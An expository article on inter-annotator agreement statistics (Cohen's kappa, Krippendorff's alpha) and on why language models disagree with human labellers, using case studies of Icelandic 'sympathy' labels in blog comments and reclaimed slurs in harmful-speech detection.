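# When human annotators agree with each other and a language model disagrees with them

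## Measuring agreement among people and with a model

Text annotation means labelling pieces of text with information such as whether a comment is hostile, what topic a speech addresses, or whether a news report describes a riot. Researchers use these labels to turn large collections of writing into data they can count. For a long time people did the labelling by hand, and researchers judged labelling software by how closely it reproduced the human labels. Large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, now do much of this work because researchers can give them the same written instructions they would give a person.

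In some studies, people agree closely with one another while the model labels the same texts differently. This disagreement shows that the model is wrong only if the people's labels capture what the study was meant to measure, and if the people and the model applied the label in the same sense. The usual agreement statistics do not show whether either condition holds.

### How a labelling study works

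A study starts with a set of texts and a codebook, the written rules for when each label applies. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend that each entry contain the label, a short definition, clarifications of what it includes and excludes, and, where useful, examples of texts that do and do not fit. One codebook they worked with, on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot partly as a violent clash between two or more sizeable groups. It excludes clashes involving state forces, a rule that someone who knew only the word "riot" would probably not guess. Students who fight the police are therefore taking part in a "violent political demonstration" under this codebook.

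Several annotators, the people who assign the labels, then label the same texts. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) lists three requirements from the older field of content analysis: a complete codebook with step-by-step instructions, stated criteria for choosing the annotators, and annotators who work independently. Many projects break these requirements by adding rules during labelling, letting annotators settle hard cases by discussion, or employing long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because they follow the written rules. A model that receives only the written rules lacks that knowledge. For this reason, Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled texts themselves without training sessions or discussion for the comparison with 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*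 (2026).

Researchers combine the separate labels for each text into one consensus label, usually by majority vote. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), for instance, used the majority label and dropped texts with a tie. The consensus label serves as ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score a model. They give the model each text with instructions and compare the label it returns with the consensus. Such a study yields two figures. Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently the annotators give the same labels to the same texts, and model-human agreement measures how closely the model's labels match theirs. The procedure does not compare the consensus with anything outside the annotators' own judgement.

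### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the proportion of texts on which two labellers give the same label. This measure can overstate how well they agree because it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who answered yes or no by tossing a coin would agree on about half the texts, and chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio describe a collection in which 95% of items have one label and 5% have another. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both choose the common label for 90.25% of items and the rare one for 0.25%. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

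Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To calculate Aₑ, one multiplies the share of texts to which the first labeller gave a label by the share to which the second gave it, then adds up these products for all labels. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and the numerator is the amount by which it did. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

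Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect by chance. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains, alpha works for any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels, and can count some disagreements as worse than others, which matters for rating scales. With two annotators, a yes/no label and no gaps it reduces to

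α = 1 − (n − 1) · o₀₁ / (n₀ · n₁)

where n is the total number of labels (twice the number of texts), n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes labels from both annotators together, and o₀₁ is the number of texts on which the two differ. Krippendorff's own example has two people judging ten items. They agree on six, and between them they give 14 noes and 6 yeses. Alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or about 0.095, so agreement on six items out of ten is hardly better than chance.

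Kappa and alpha calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each labeller's own rate of saying yes, while alpha pools the rates. The results are nearly the same when both labellers use the label equally often. If one uses it far more often, kappa treats part of the resulting disagreement as expected, while alpha counts all of it. Artstein and Poesio therefore prefer pooled measures such as alpha for judging whether a labelling procedure would give the same result if other people used it.

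Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level of agreement as "little more than a black art". By convention, most computational linguists treat values above 0.8 as good agreement and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. On a scale better known in medicine, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as "substantial".

### A worked example with 100 comments

Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 blog comments as sympathetic or not. Each marks 20 comments as sympathetic, and 18 of those are the same. A alone marks two comments, B alone marks two, and neither marks the other 78. They agree on 96 comments, so the observed agreement, Aₒ, is 0.96. Each says yes to a fifth of the comments, so the agreement expected by chance, Aₑ, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.875, or about 0.88. Alpha is 1 − (199 × 4) / (160 × 40), which is also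 about 0.88.

A model labels the same comments and marks 60, including all 20 that A marked. It agrees with A on those 20 and on the 40 comments that neither marked, so Aₒ is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29. Alpha is lower, at about 0.17, because it does not adjust for the difference between A's 20 marks and the model's 60.

On these figures, the annotators agree well and the model does badly. The model marked all 20 comments that A marked and 40 others, so their disagreement comes entirely from the model's wider use of the word. Any labeller that marks 60 comments where A marks 20 must differ from A on at least 40 labels, so its kappa cannot be above 0.29.

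A second model also marks 20 comments, but only nine of them are ones that A marked. It misses 11 of A's comments and marks 11 others instead, yet its kappa is slightly higher than the first model's.

| Compared with A | Both mark | Only A marks | Only the other marks | Neither marks | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator B | 18 | 2 | 2 | 78 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
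| Model that marks 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Model that marks 20 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Scoring the broad model against a consensus label instead of against A alone changes little. If we drop the four comments on which A and B disagree, 96 remain, and the model's kappa on them is between 0.26 and 0.28, depending on how the model labelled the two comments that only B marked.

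Artstein and Poesio prove that if two annotators use a rare label equally often, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other also gave. For A and B, that share is 18 out of 20, or 0.90, and kappa is 0.875. Because kappa corrects for chance, their agreement on the 78 comments that neither marked adds almost nothing to it. If sympathy were much rarer, and A and B each marked two comments but had only one in common, they would agree on 98 comments out of 100, but kappa would be 0.49. It would be 1 if they marked the same two comments, and just below zero if they had none in common.

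The same pattern appears in real data. Nakamura and colleagues relabelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, the annotators agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet alpha was below 0.45. The climate security label had a pairwise agreement of 87% and an alpha of 0.43, while the fiscal policy label had an agreement of 88% and an alpha of 0.73. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, arguing that annotators who hardly ever agree on the rare label have not shown that they can tell it from the common one. They have a point, but an alpha that depends on a handful of texts is also unstable, and a low one may reflect little more than a small sample.

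### Reliability, validity and the meaning of a label

Labels are reliable if repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, and valid if they capture the concept the study set out to measure. Inter-annotator agreement is direct evidence only of reliability. Artstein and Poesio treat agreement as a precondition for showing validity but not a guarantee of it, since two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

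The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish random error from systematic error. Random error makes repeated measurements inconsistent, which is a failure of reliability, while systematic error, or bias, pushes them in a consistent direction. A bias that every annotator shares therefore does not show up in their kappa.

Researchers can increase reliability by sacrificing validity. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is very easy to replicate but usually fails to capture the concept. If a codebook called a comment sympathetic whenever it contained the word "sorry", annotators would reach a kappa close to 1. But they would label "sorry, but that is nonsense" as sympathetic and miss every condolence that didn't use the word.

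Adcock and Collier distinguish the background concept, which is the whole range of meanings people associate with a word, from the systematized concept, which is the specific version a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition. Below these they place indicators, which are the procedures for classifying cases, and then scores. In a labelling study, the codebook's instructions are part of the indicator and the labels are the scores. Adcock and Collier would judge validity against the systematized concept and treat disputes over the background concept separately. On that view, a study must specify which version of sympathy it adopts before anyone can say whether "sympathetic" is the correct label for a comment.

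Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad background concept to a measuring instrument, without first defining precisely what they want to measure. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both came with only broad definitions, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own understanding of what a stereotype is, including whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. These understandings may conflict, but they may also coincide if the annotators have similar backgrounds. The study will then report high agreement even though the annotators were following a rule it never stated.

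People and models can differ over a word's scope, the range of cases it covers. Halterman and Keith note that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies supporting a person or issue, while CAMEO, a classification scheme for political events, excludes gatherings supporting a person or policy from its protest category. People and models can also differ over connotation, what a word suggests beyond the cases it covers, such as approval, hostility or a typical occasion. The Icelandic word *samúð* translates "sympathy" but tends to suggest condolences after a death. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues say this may be why their annotators and model disagreed on it. An annotator who thinks of funerals will mark fewer comments, so connotation can narrow scope in practice.

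Definitional drift is a change over time in what a label means. If a team decides halfway through that "good luck" counts as sympathetic, identical comments will have different labels in the first and last batches. Drift can also happen without any decision, when annotators depart from the rule or when ordinary usage changes.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

When a model's label differs from a human's, Nakamura and colleagues write that the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow more than one defensible label. If the annotators agree closely, the third explanation is limited to differences between the annotators as a group and the model, because a text that is simply ambiguous would normally divide the annotators too. When two agreement coefficients are compared, the gap between them may also come from the statistics themselves. The coefficients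 cannot distinguish these explanations, so further tests are needed, such as relabelling the texts under a more precise rule.

The model may apply the study's own version of the concept but get the case wrong, for instance by reading mock condolences as sincere. The model in the table that found nine of A's 20 comments seems to have made this kind of error, although the counts alone do not prove it.

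People and a model may also disagree because of a concept mismatch, in which they use the same word for different sets of cases. This would be true of the model that marked 60 comments if, say, its 40 extra comments wish somebody luck and A and B reserve "sympathetic" for responses to misfortune. Whether the mismatch is the model's error depends on its instructions. If it received only the bare word, nothing in the prompt showed that the annotators used it narrowly. If it received a full codebook, it should have followed the definition, though Halterman and Keith warn that a model may instead apply the general meaning it learned in training. Wallach and colleagues make a related point about measuring instruments. When two instruments rest on the same precise definition, different results point to a fault in how one of them works, but when the definitions differ, the fault may lie in a definition,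 an instrument or both.

If the annotators share a bias, the model can be right where all of them are wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that a stock recommendation deserves more confidence when it comes from an optimist and a pessimist than when it comes from two like-minded analysts, even though like-minded analysts agree more often. Similar annotators can therefore produce a high alpha that is weak evidence about the texts. Artstein and Poesio advise using more than two annotators, partly to make it less likely that all of them share an unusual reading of the rules. Adding annotators from the same pool would not help much if the whole pool shares a bias.

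Finally, the gap may be a statistical artefact. Alpha among annotators can use only texts that at least two people labelled, whereas a model's kappa may also use texts that one person labelled. If the overlap is small, or if the label is much rarer in one set than in the other, the two figures can differ even if the model is no worse than an additional annotator. Reporting alpha for the people and kappa for the model is a less likely cause. On the same labels, kappa is never lower than a pooled measure such as alpha, apart from alpha's small-sample correction, so using kappa for the model tends to make the gap look smaller. The broad model in the example scores 0.29 on kappa and 0.17 on alpha.

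## The word "sympathy" in Icelandic blog comments

Friðriksdóttir and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to label about 800,000 comments from the Icelandic site blog.is, and volunteers then checked some of its work. For the label "sympathy", the researchers report high agreement among the volunteers (an alpha of 0.83) but low agreement between the model and the consensus label (a kappa of 0.24). They suggest that the volunteers may have taken *samúð*, the Icelandic word for sympathy, to mean condolences after a death, a narrower reading than the model's.

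The explanation is plausible, but it is much less certain that the volunteers agreed closely. A table in the same paper lists their alpha as 0.53, based on only 63 comments.

### How the study produced its labels

The model rated each comment on 25 labels in one pass. Its system prompt, in English, described the model as an expert at analysing Icelandic blog comments. It also received the earlier comments in the thread and the beginning of the blog post. It rated most labels from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

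Many of the behaviours are rare, so a random sample would have contained few examples. The researchers instead picked 1,200 comments for each label: 600 that the model had rated 5, 500 that it had rated 1, and 100 random ones shared by all labels. Volunteers then answered yes or no, one label at a time. For sympathy, they finished 460 of the 1,200 comments. The model had rated most of these 1 or 5, including most of those on which the volunteers disagreed with it, so doubtful middle ratings can't explain much of the low kappa.

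The 170 volunteers were unpaid, though one would win a prize. Most came from Facebook groups, where the researchers had advertised the project as a way to fight hate speech, and about 65% had a university degree. Volunteers gave 114 labels on average, but the median was 27.5, so a small number of people gave many of the labels. Participation also fell for labels late in the sequence, and Friðriksdóttir and colleagues warn that the labels with fewer answers may reflect the habits of particular annotators.

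The Icelandic instructions defined sympathy as compassion, pity or understanding of another person's situation, which is much broader than condolences. But the researchers also told the volunteers that their personal judgement was crucial and that there were no strictly right or wrong answers, so the volunteers were free to follow their own sense of the word. They probably saw the word *samúð*, since Einarsson, Friðriksdóttir and Arnardóttir (2024), who released the data, use it in their Icelandic description of this task.

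Volunteers could also choose to compare their answers with the model's predictions as they worked, although the instructions told them not to try to match it. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues do not report how many did so. Volunteers swayed by the predictions would have moved closer to the model, which raises its kappa, and closer to one another, which raises alpha. The volunteers' independent judgements may therefore have agreed less with the model than the kappa of 0.24 suggests, and less with one another than the reported alpha suggests.

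### Two values for the same alpha

The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table for nearly every label the text discusses. The mismatch is in both the preprint and the published version by Friðriksdóttir and colleagues.

| Label | Alpha in the text | Alpha in the table | Kappa in the text | Kappa in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Disgust | 0.92 | 0.86 | not given | 0.53 |
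| Fear | 0.24 | 0.43 | not given | 0.60 |
| Mansplaining | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Sentiment | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Politeness | not given | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The text probably contains results from an earlier count with fewer labels. Small samples tend to give extreme values, and all five alphas in the text are further from the table's average of 0.58 than the matching values in the table. There seems to have been more than one count, since the paper gives a total of 19,301 annotations and Einarsson and colleagues list 19,828 entries in the released data, although skipped comments might account for the difference.

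The table is the safer source because it also gives the number of comments behind each value. Its alpha for sympathy is 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.67, so the human annotators did not agree closely. Using the table's figures also reduces the gap between the volunteers and the model from 0.59 to 0.28.

### How much 63 comments can show

Of the 460 comments, 63 had labels from two or more people. Comments averaged 1.15 labels each, or about 529 in all, so those 63 had just over two each. Alpha therefore depends on about 130 labels. For the other 397 comments (86%), the "consensus" is one person's label.

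Friðriksdóttir and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them roughly by treating the comments as a random sample, assuming exactly two labels for each of the 63, and using a normal approximation. The estimates also depend on the share of yes answers, which the paper does not give. The volunteers may have said yes to half the comments, about as often as the model did, given that half of the candidates had a rating of 5.

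The other possibility follows from the translation explanation. If the model labeled half the comments "yes", a kappa of 0.25 means that it matched the consensus on 62.5% of all the comments and differed on 37.5%, or about 170. If it differed only because it applied the word more broadly, the volunteers labeled 12.5% of the comments "yes" (50% minus 37.5%), and the model labeled all of those "yes" too.

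| Reported value | Comments | 95% interval if volunteers said yes to half | 95% interval if they said yes to one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha of 0.53 | 63 | 0.32 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.85 |
| Alpha of 0.83 | 63 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| Kappa of 0.25 | 460 | 0.16 to 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

If the labels are split evenly between yes and no, 15 disputed comments out of 63 give an alpha of 0.53, and five or six give 0.83. If only one label in eight is a yes, just six or seven disputed comments give an alpha of 0.53.

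Intervals this wide are normal for samples of this size. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged whether items in Icelandic tests for language models were valid or flawed. For one test, alpha was 0.54 on 109 items, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.72. For another, alpha was 0.74 on only 20 items, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.

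If 0.83 is right, the volunteers clearly agreed with one another better than the model agreed with them. With 0.53 the matter is less clear. The difference of 0.28 has an interval of about 0.05 to 0.51 if the volunteers said yes to half the comments, and of about −0.04 to 0.60 if they said yes to one in eight. (This treats the two coefficients as independent, which is not quite true because the 63 comments count towards both.)

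Still, disagreement among the volunteers can't by itself explain why the model did so badly. Suppose every comment has a right answer, half of the right answers are yes, and each annotator independently makes a mistake with probability *e*. The kappa between two annotators is then (1 − 2*e*)², and the kappa between either annotator and a model that is always right is 1 − 2*e*. An alpha of 0.53 implies that *e* is about 0.14, so a perfect model would score about 0.73 against one volunteer's labels, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.25.

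An earlier study of the same website makes it harder to say how consistently Icelanders recognise sympathy. In *Ice and Fire*, Friðriksdóttir, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) had three annotators with degrees in Icelandic label randomly chosen comments. Sympathy had the lowest agreement of the eight tasks compared, with an alpha of 0.08. The annotators disagreed on only 13 of the 117 comments that two of them had labelled, but calculating backwards from alpha shows that only one comment was labelled sympathetic by both. They disagreed more often on encouragement, on 18 of 117 comments, yet alpha was 0.38 because eight comments were labelled encouraging by both.

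The rise from 0.08 to 0.53 or 0.83 may therefore reflect the choice of comments more than a clearer idea of sympathy. Hundreds of comments that the model had rated 5 would have given the later volunteers many more obvious cases. The 2024 result also counts a little against the translation explanation. If all Icelanders understood *samúð* as condolences after a death, three graduates in Icelandic should have had little trouble agreeing on which comments offered them. But a single shared yes is weak evidence, and these annotators could not skip comments they found unclear.

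### What the other labels suggest

In the table, alpha exceeds kappa by 0.2 or more only for sympathy, disgust and surprise. Kappa is higher than alpha for ten of the 25 labels.

| Label | Comments with two or more labels | Alpha among annotators | Kappa with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 32 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Surprise | 23 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Encouragement | 69 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Politeness | 286 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
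| Sympathy | 63 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Constructiveness | 71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Toxicity | 585 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Mansplaining | 136 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Constructiveness and toxicity are useful comparisons because the volunteers agreed on them about as well as they did on sympathy, but the model's kappa was at least twice as high as it was for sympathy. Encouragement is even closer to sympathy, since both labels concern supportive comments and the researchers based both on the same earlier English dataset. The model reached 0.66 on encouragement, so it evidently could recognise kindness in Icelandic, and something about sympathy in particular seems to have caused its low kappa there. This is the best support in the study for the translation explanation.

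The model did best on politeness, where its kappa of 0.80 was higher than the volunteers' alpha of 0.67. The study hardly defined politeness, so the volunteers and the model must have had much the same everyday idea of it. The sample made the task easier because it was mostly comments that the model considered either very polite or not polite at all, but the researchers chose the sympathy comments in the same way.

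Disgust shows the same pattern as sympathy, with higher agreement among the volunteers. Its alpha of 0.86 corresponds to about two disputed comments out of 32. If yes and no were evenly split, the interval would be about 0.68 to 1 for alpha and 0.44 to 0.62 for kappa, so the gap between the two is probably real. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini did not have a good grasp of disgust or surprise. They suggest that the disagreement over sympathy comes from a difference in meaning and the disagreement over the other two from a failure of the model, but they test neither explanation.

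The result for surprise is weaker. Only 23 comments had two labels, and the interval for alpha runs from about 0.48 to 1. The model gave a 5 for surprise to 27 of the 800,000 comments, so the researchers could not have found the 600 they wanted, and at most 27 of the 359 comments that the volunteers labelled can have had that rating. If only a 5 counted as a yes, the small number of 5s would have been enough to limit the model's kappa. For example, if the volunteers had found surprise in 72 comments, including all 27 that the model rated 5, kappa would have been at most 0.49.

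Singling out the labels with the highest alphas also calls for caution. The four labels for which more than 250 comments had two or more answers all have alphas between 0.52 and 0.67. Among the eight labels with fewer than 50 such comments, alpha ranges from 0.33 to 0.86. Some concepts are harder to label than others, but chance also produces a wide spread in samples this small, so choosing labels for high human agreement will tend to select those with alphas that are high by chance.

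For mansplaining, the researchers told the volunteers to use the label only when a man was patronising a woman. They did not tell the model this explicitly, although they note that many people take it for granted. This difference alone could make the model mark more comments. But the volunteers also disagreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.28, so there was no firm consensus to compare the model with. The rule was also hard to apply because the volunteers saw only the author's initials and a gender inferred by the model. Traditional Icelandic surnames reveal gender through the endings *-son* and *-dóttir*, but 14,280 of the 24,193 author names had neither.

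### What words for sympathy cover

The English word "sympathy" covers much more than bereavement. Dictionary.com's usage note on *compassion* says that "sympathy" most commonly means sharing someone else's emotions, especially sadness, and applies to negative situations in general. Merriam-Webster's *compassion* entry lists sympathy, pity, commiseration and condolence among the synonyms. Condolence is thus one kind of sympathy in English, and a model relying on the English word could reasonably include kind words about an illness or a lost job.

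Icelandic has several words for sympathy and empathy. The literary scholar Steinþórsdóttir uses *samlíðan* for empathy and notes that some writers distinguish it from *samhygð*, which they use for understanding another person's feelings without necessarily sharing them. The study's definition includes compassion, pity and understanding, so it covers some of what these writers would divide between different words. An Icelander who read it under the heading *samúð* might well have thought the heading did not quite fit.

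Related words in neighbouring languages can also develop different meanings. Norwegian *samhug* now means fellow feeling or sympathy, but ordbøkene.no traces it to an Old Norse word for consent. *Semantic Prosody in Icelandic* (2021), an article on the favourable or unfavourable associations that words acquire through use, compares Icelandic *fremja* with Swedish *främja*. Both come from *fram*, "forward", but the Swedish word now typically means "promote", while the Icelandic one is used much like Scandinavian *begå*, "commit".

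Languages also differ in which feelings they name and which they group together. Icelandic has its own word for pleasure in other people's misfortune, *Þórðargleði*, while English borrowed "schadenfreude" from German (The Reykjavík Grapevine, *Word Of The Issue*, 2017). *Ice and Fire* found that the standard list of basic emotions had no good place for this feeling. Icelanders also tend to use one word, *kaldhæðni*, for both sarcasm and irony. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues therefore asked about the two together, but both alpha and kappa were still below 0.3.

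All this makes a mismatch over sympathy believable, but it doesn't show that one occurred. The researchers base the claim that *samúð* suggests a death on their own observation, without citing a dictionary or a count of how people use the word. They also don't report whether the model marked more comments than the volunteers did, which must be true if the explanation is correct.

Differences in procedure could also have produced the gap. The model always received the beginning of the blog post and the earlier comments, whereas the volunteers had to open them. "This must be so hard for you" is sympathetic under a post about a sick child but could be mockery under a post about politics. In *Ice and Fire*, where the software recorded what people opened, annotators mostly labelled comments without looking at the context. If the later volunteers did the same, they may have missed sympathy that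 was apparent only in context. The model also rated sympathy alongside 24 other labels, including encouragement, while the volunteers rated it on its own.

### How to test the translation explanation

Newer models might do better on the same comments, but the published results do not cover sympathy. Ingimundarson and colleagues list the corpus among the Icelandic tests on EuroEval, a public leaderboard that compares language models in European languages, but EuroEval uses only the sentiment labels. They left the corpus out of their own audit because some of them had helped to create it. *Ice and Fire* tests an earlier and larger model, GPT-4-turbo, on seven tasks, but not on sympathy.

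The released data contain each volunteer's answer and identifier, which is enough to recalculate alpha and settle whether 0.53 or 0.83 is correct. They also show how often the volunteers said yes. A share near one in eight would fit the narrow reading of *samúð*. A share near one half would mean that the volunteers often saw sympathy where the model did not, which a narrower meaning can't explain. The fields that Einarsson and colleagues describe do not include the model's ratings, so comparing individual comments would require running the model again with the published prompt.

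A relabelling experiment could test the explanation. Researchers would randomly assign new Icelandic-speaking annotators to three groups, give them all the same comments and context, and hide the model's predictions.

| Instruction to the group | Expected result if *samúð* caused the gap | Expected result if the model misread the comments |
|---|---|---|
| The original definition under the heading *samúð* | Few yes answers, and a kappa with the model near 0.25 | A kappa near 0.25 |
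| The same definition without the word *samúð* | Many more yes answers, mostly on comments that the model rated 5, and a much higher kappa | Little change |
| Only condolences after a death | Nearly the same answers as under *samúð* | Fewer yes answers than under *samúð* |

Leaving out the word is better than replacing it with *samlíðan* or *samhygð*, which have connotations of their own. Before the experiment, someone who has not seen any of the labels should record which comments respond to a death. If the translation explanation is right, most of the disagreement with the model will be about comments that do not. The model should also relabel every comment under the condolence rule, in Icelandic. If its kappa with the *samúð* group then rose to near the 0.66 it reached on encouragement, that would be strong evidence that the model could recognise what the volunteers had in mind.

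The experiment would need more overlap between annotators than the original study had. For an alpha of about 0.7 and an even split of yes and no, narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side takes roughly 200 comments with two labels each. The volunteers in the original study gave about 529 labels for sympathy, enough for 260 comments if the researchers had assigned every comment to two people.

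## Reclaimed slurs and new slang

The Icelandic volunteers and GPT-4o mini may have disagreed because "sympathy" and *samúð* are different words. People and models can also disagree over a single word in one language when its connotations depend on who uses it or when. A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is a term of abuse that members of the group it targets use among themselves to express pride or friendship. The same sentence can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, so a model that receives only the sentence has to guess which is meant.

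### The same texts with two kinds of speaker

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. From tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they selected ones that contained a slur but did not seem to use it as an insult, and that Detoxify, an automatic classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another [slur] coworker", then filled each blank with each of eight slurs in turn, which gave 872 texts.

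Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organisation Queer in AI, labelled the texts as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Two annotators judged each text twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (in-group) and once assuming that the author did not (out-group). They labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

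The written rule explains part of that difference. It lists nine things that count as harmful only when an out-group member does them, including using a slur as an insult and stereotyping a minority. Under the rule, an in-group author causes harm only by making someone reasonably afraid of injury or by defending an oppressive system such as sexism. Annotators who followed the rule had few grounds for calling an in-group author's text harmful, so their agreement reflects the rule as well as their own sense of the words.

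The two annotators gave the same answer on 83% of texts with an in-group author and 69.5% with an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, but the ordinary formula does not produce these values. Two annotators who use three labels in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so 83% agreement gives a kappa of at most 0.75. The researchers may have used a weighted version that counts "harmful" versus "uncertain" as a partial disagreement. They also removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless, so agreement was higher on the remaining texts than on the whole set.

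### How three older models judged the texts

The study tested GPT-3.5, from 2022, and LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Their scores are out of date, but the comparison between prompts is still useful. Every prompt contained the annotators' definition of harm. The plain prompt gave no information about the author, a second stated whether the author was in-group or out-group, and a third added four worked examples with reasoning.

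Dorn and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged texts that the annotators also called harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the model flagged. We can estimate how many harmless texts each model flagged from these two measures and the 15.5% figure.

| Model and prompt, in-group author | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.18 | 0.97 | 81% |
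| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 37% |
| LLaMA 2, plain | 0.19 | 0.90 | 70% |
| LLaMA 2, author stated | 0.18 | 0.92 | 77% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Mistral, plain | 0.24 | 0.65 | 38% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 11% |

With the plain prompt, a model gives each text one score, so it cannot match two opposite sets of labels. GPT-3.5's answers were much closer to the out-group labels, in effect treating every author as an outsider. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.72 against the out-group labels and about 0.30 against the in-group labels.

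The slur itself seems to have caused much of this hostile reading. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores under the plain prompt. The share for the models fell as the prompt included more context.

Dorn and colleagues also conclude that the models did worst on 464 texts whose wording makes it obvious that the author belongs to the in-group, for instance by saying "us". No F1 score on these texts was above 0.24. But the reported recall values for this subset are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that it contained only 15 harmful texts, and precision is bound to be low when so few texts are harmful. Estimated by the same method, the shares of harmless texts in this subset that the three models flagged under the plain prompt were roughly 60%, 45% and 30%. These rates are lower than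 their overall rates, so the models probably made some use of the clues, though far too little.

### Telling the model who is speaking

Stating the author's group did not close the gap, so the models lacked more than information about the speaker. For out-group authors, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.65 to 0.80 for LLaMA 2, but fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for Mistral. For in-group authors, GPT-3.5 improved from about 0.30 to 0.39 and LLaMA 2 did not improve. Even when given both the definition and the author's group, LLaMA 2 flagged about three quarters of the texts that the annotators considered harmless. This was an error in applying the definition, which exempted most of what an in-group author might say.

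Worked examples had a larger effect, cutting LLaMA 2's rate of false flags from about 77% to 21% while the model still found 78% of the harmful texts. Mistral also flagged fewer harmless texts with examples, but it missed most of the harmful ones.

Tests of somewhat newer models use a different set of texts, on which the annotators agreed much less. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur for gay men). Twenty-one annotators from the communities concerned labelled the posts without training. When they assumed the author was a member of the in-group and judged whether the post used the slur in a reclaimed sense, their agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

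*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several purpose-built moderation systems, against the majority answers to this question. Kappa with the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every value was negative, and the highest was 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that no system reliably agrees with community judgement. But the annotators agreed with one another about the n-word no better than chance, so the models had no dependable consensus to match, and their low kappa cannot show that they misunderstood the word.

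Some of the failures are clear whichever annotators one trusts. WildGuard, a filter designed mainly for conversations with chatbots, flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed and nearly all the others too, so it is useless for telling the two uses apart.

Chance and Chang also tried a prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory uses and described reclaimed use as an expression of in-group identity. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems, but fell for Llama 3 and a smaller model, WildChat. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, they instead added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the improvement came from the model becoming more lenient towards all posts, including real abuse.

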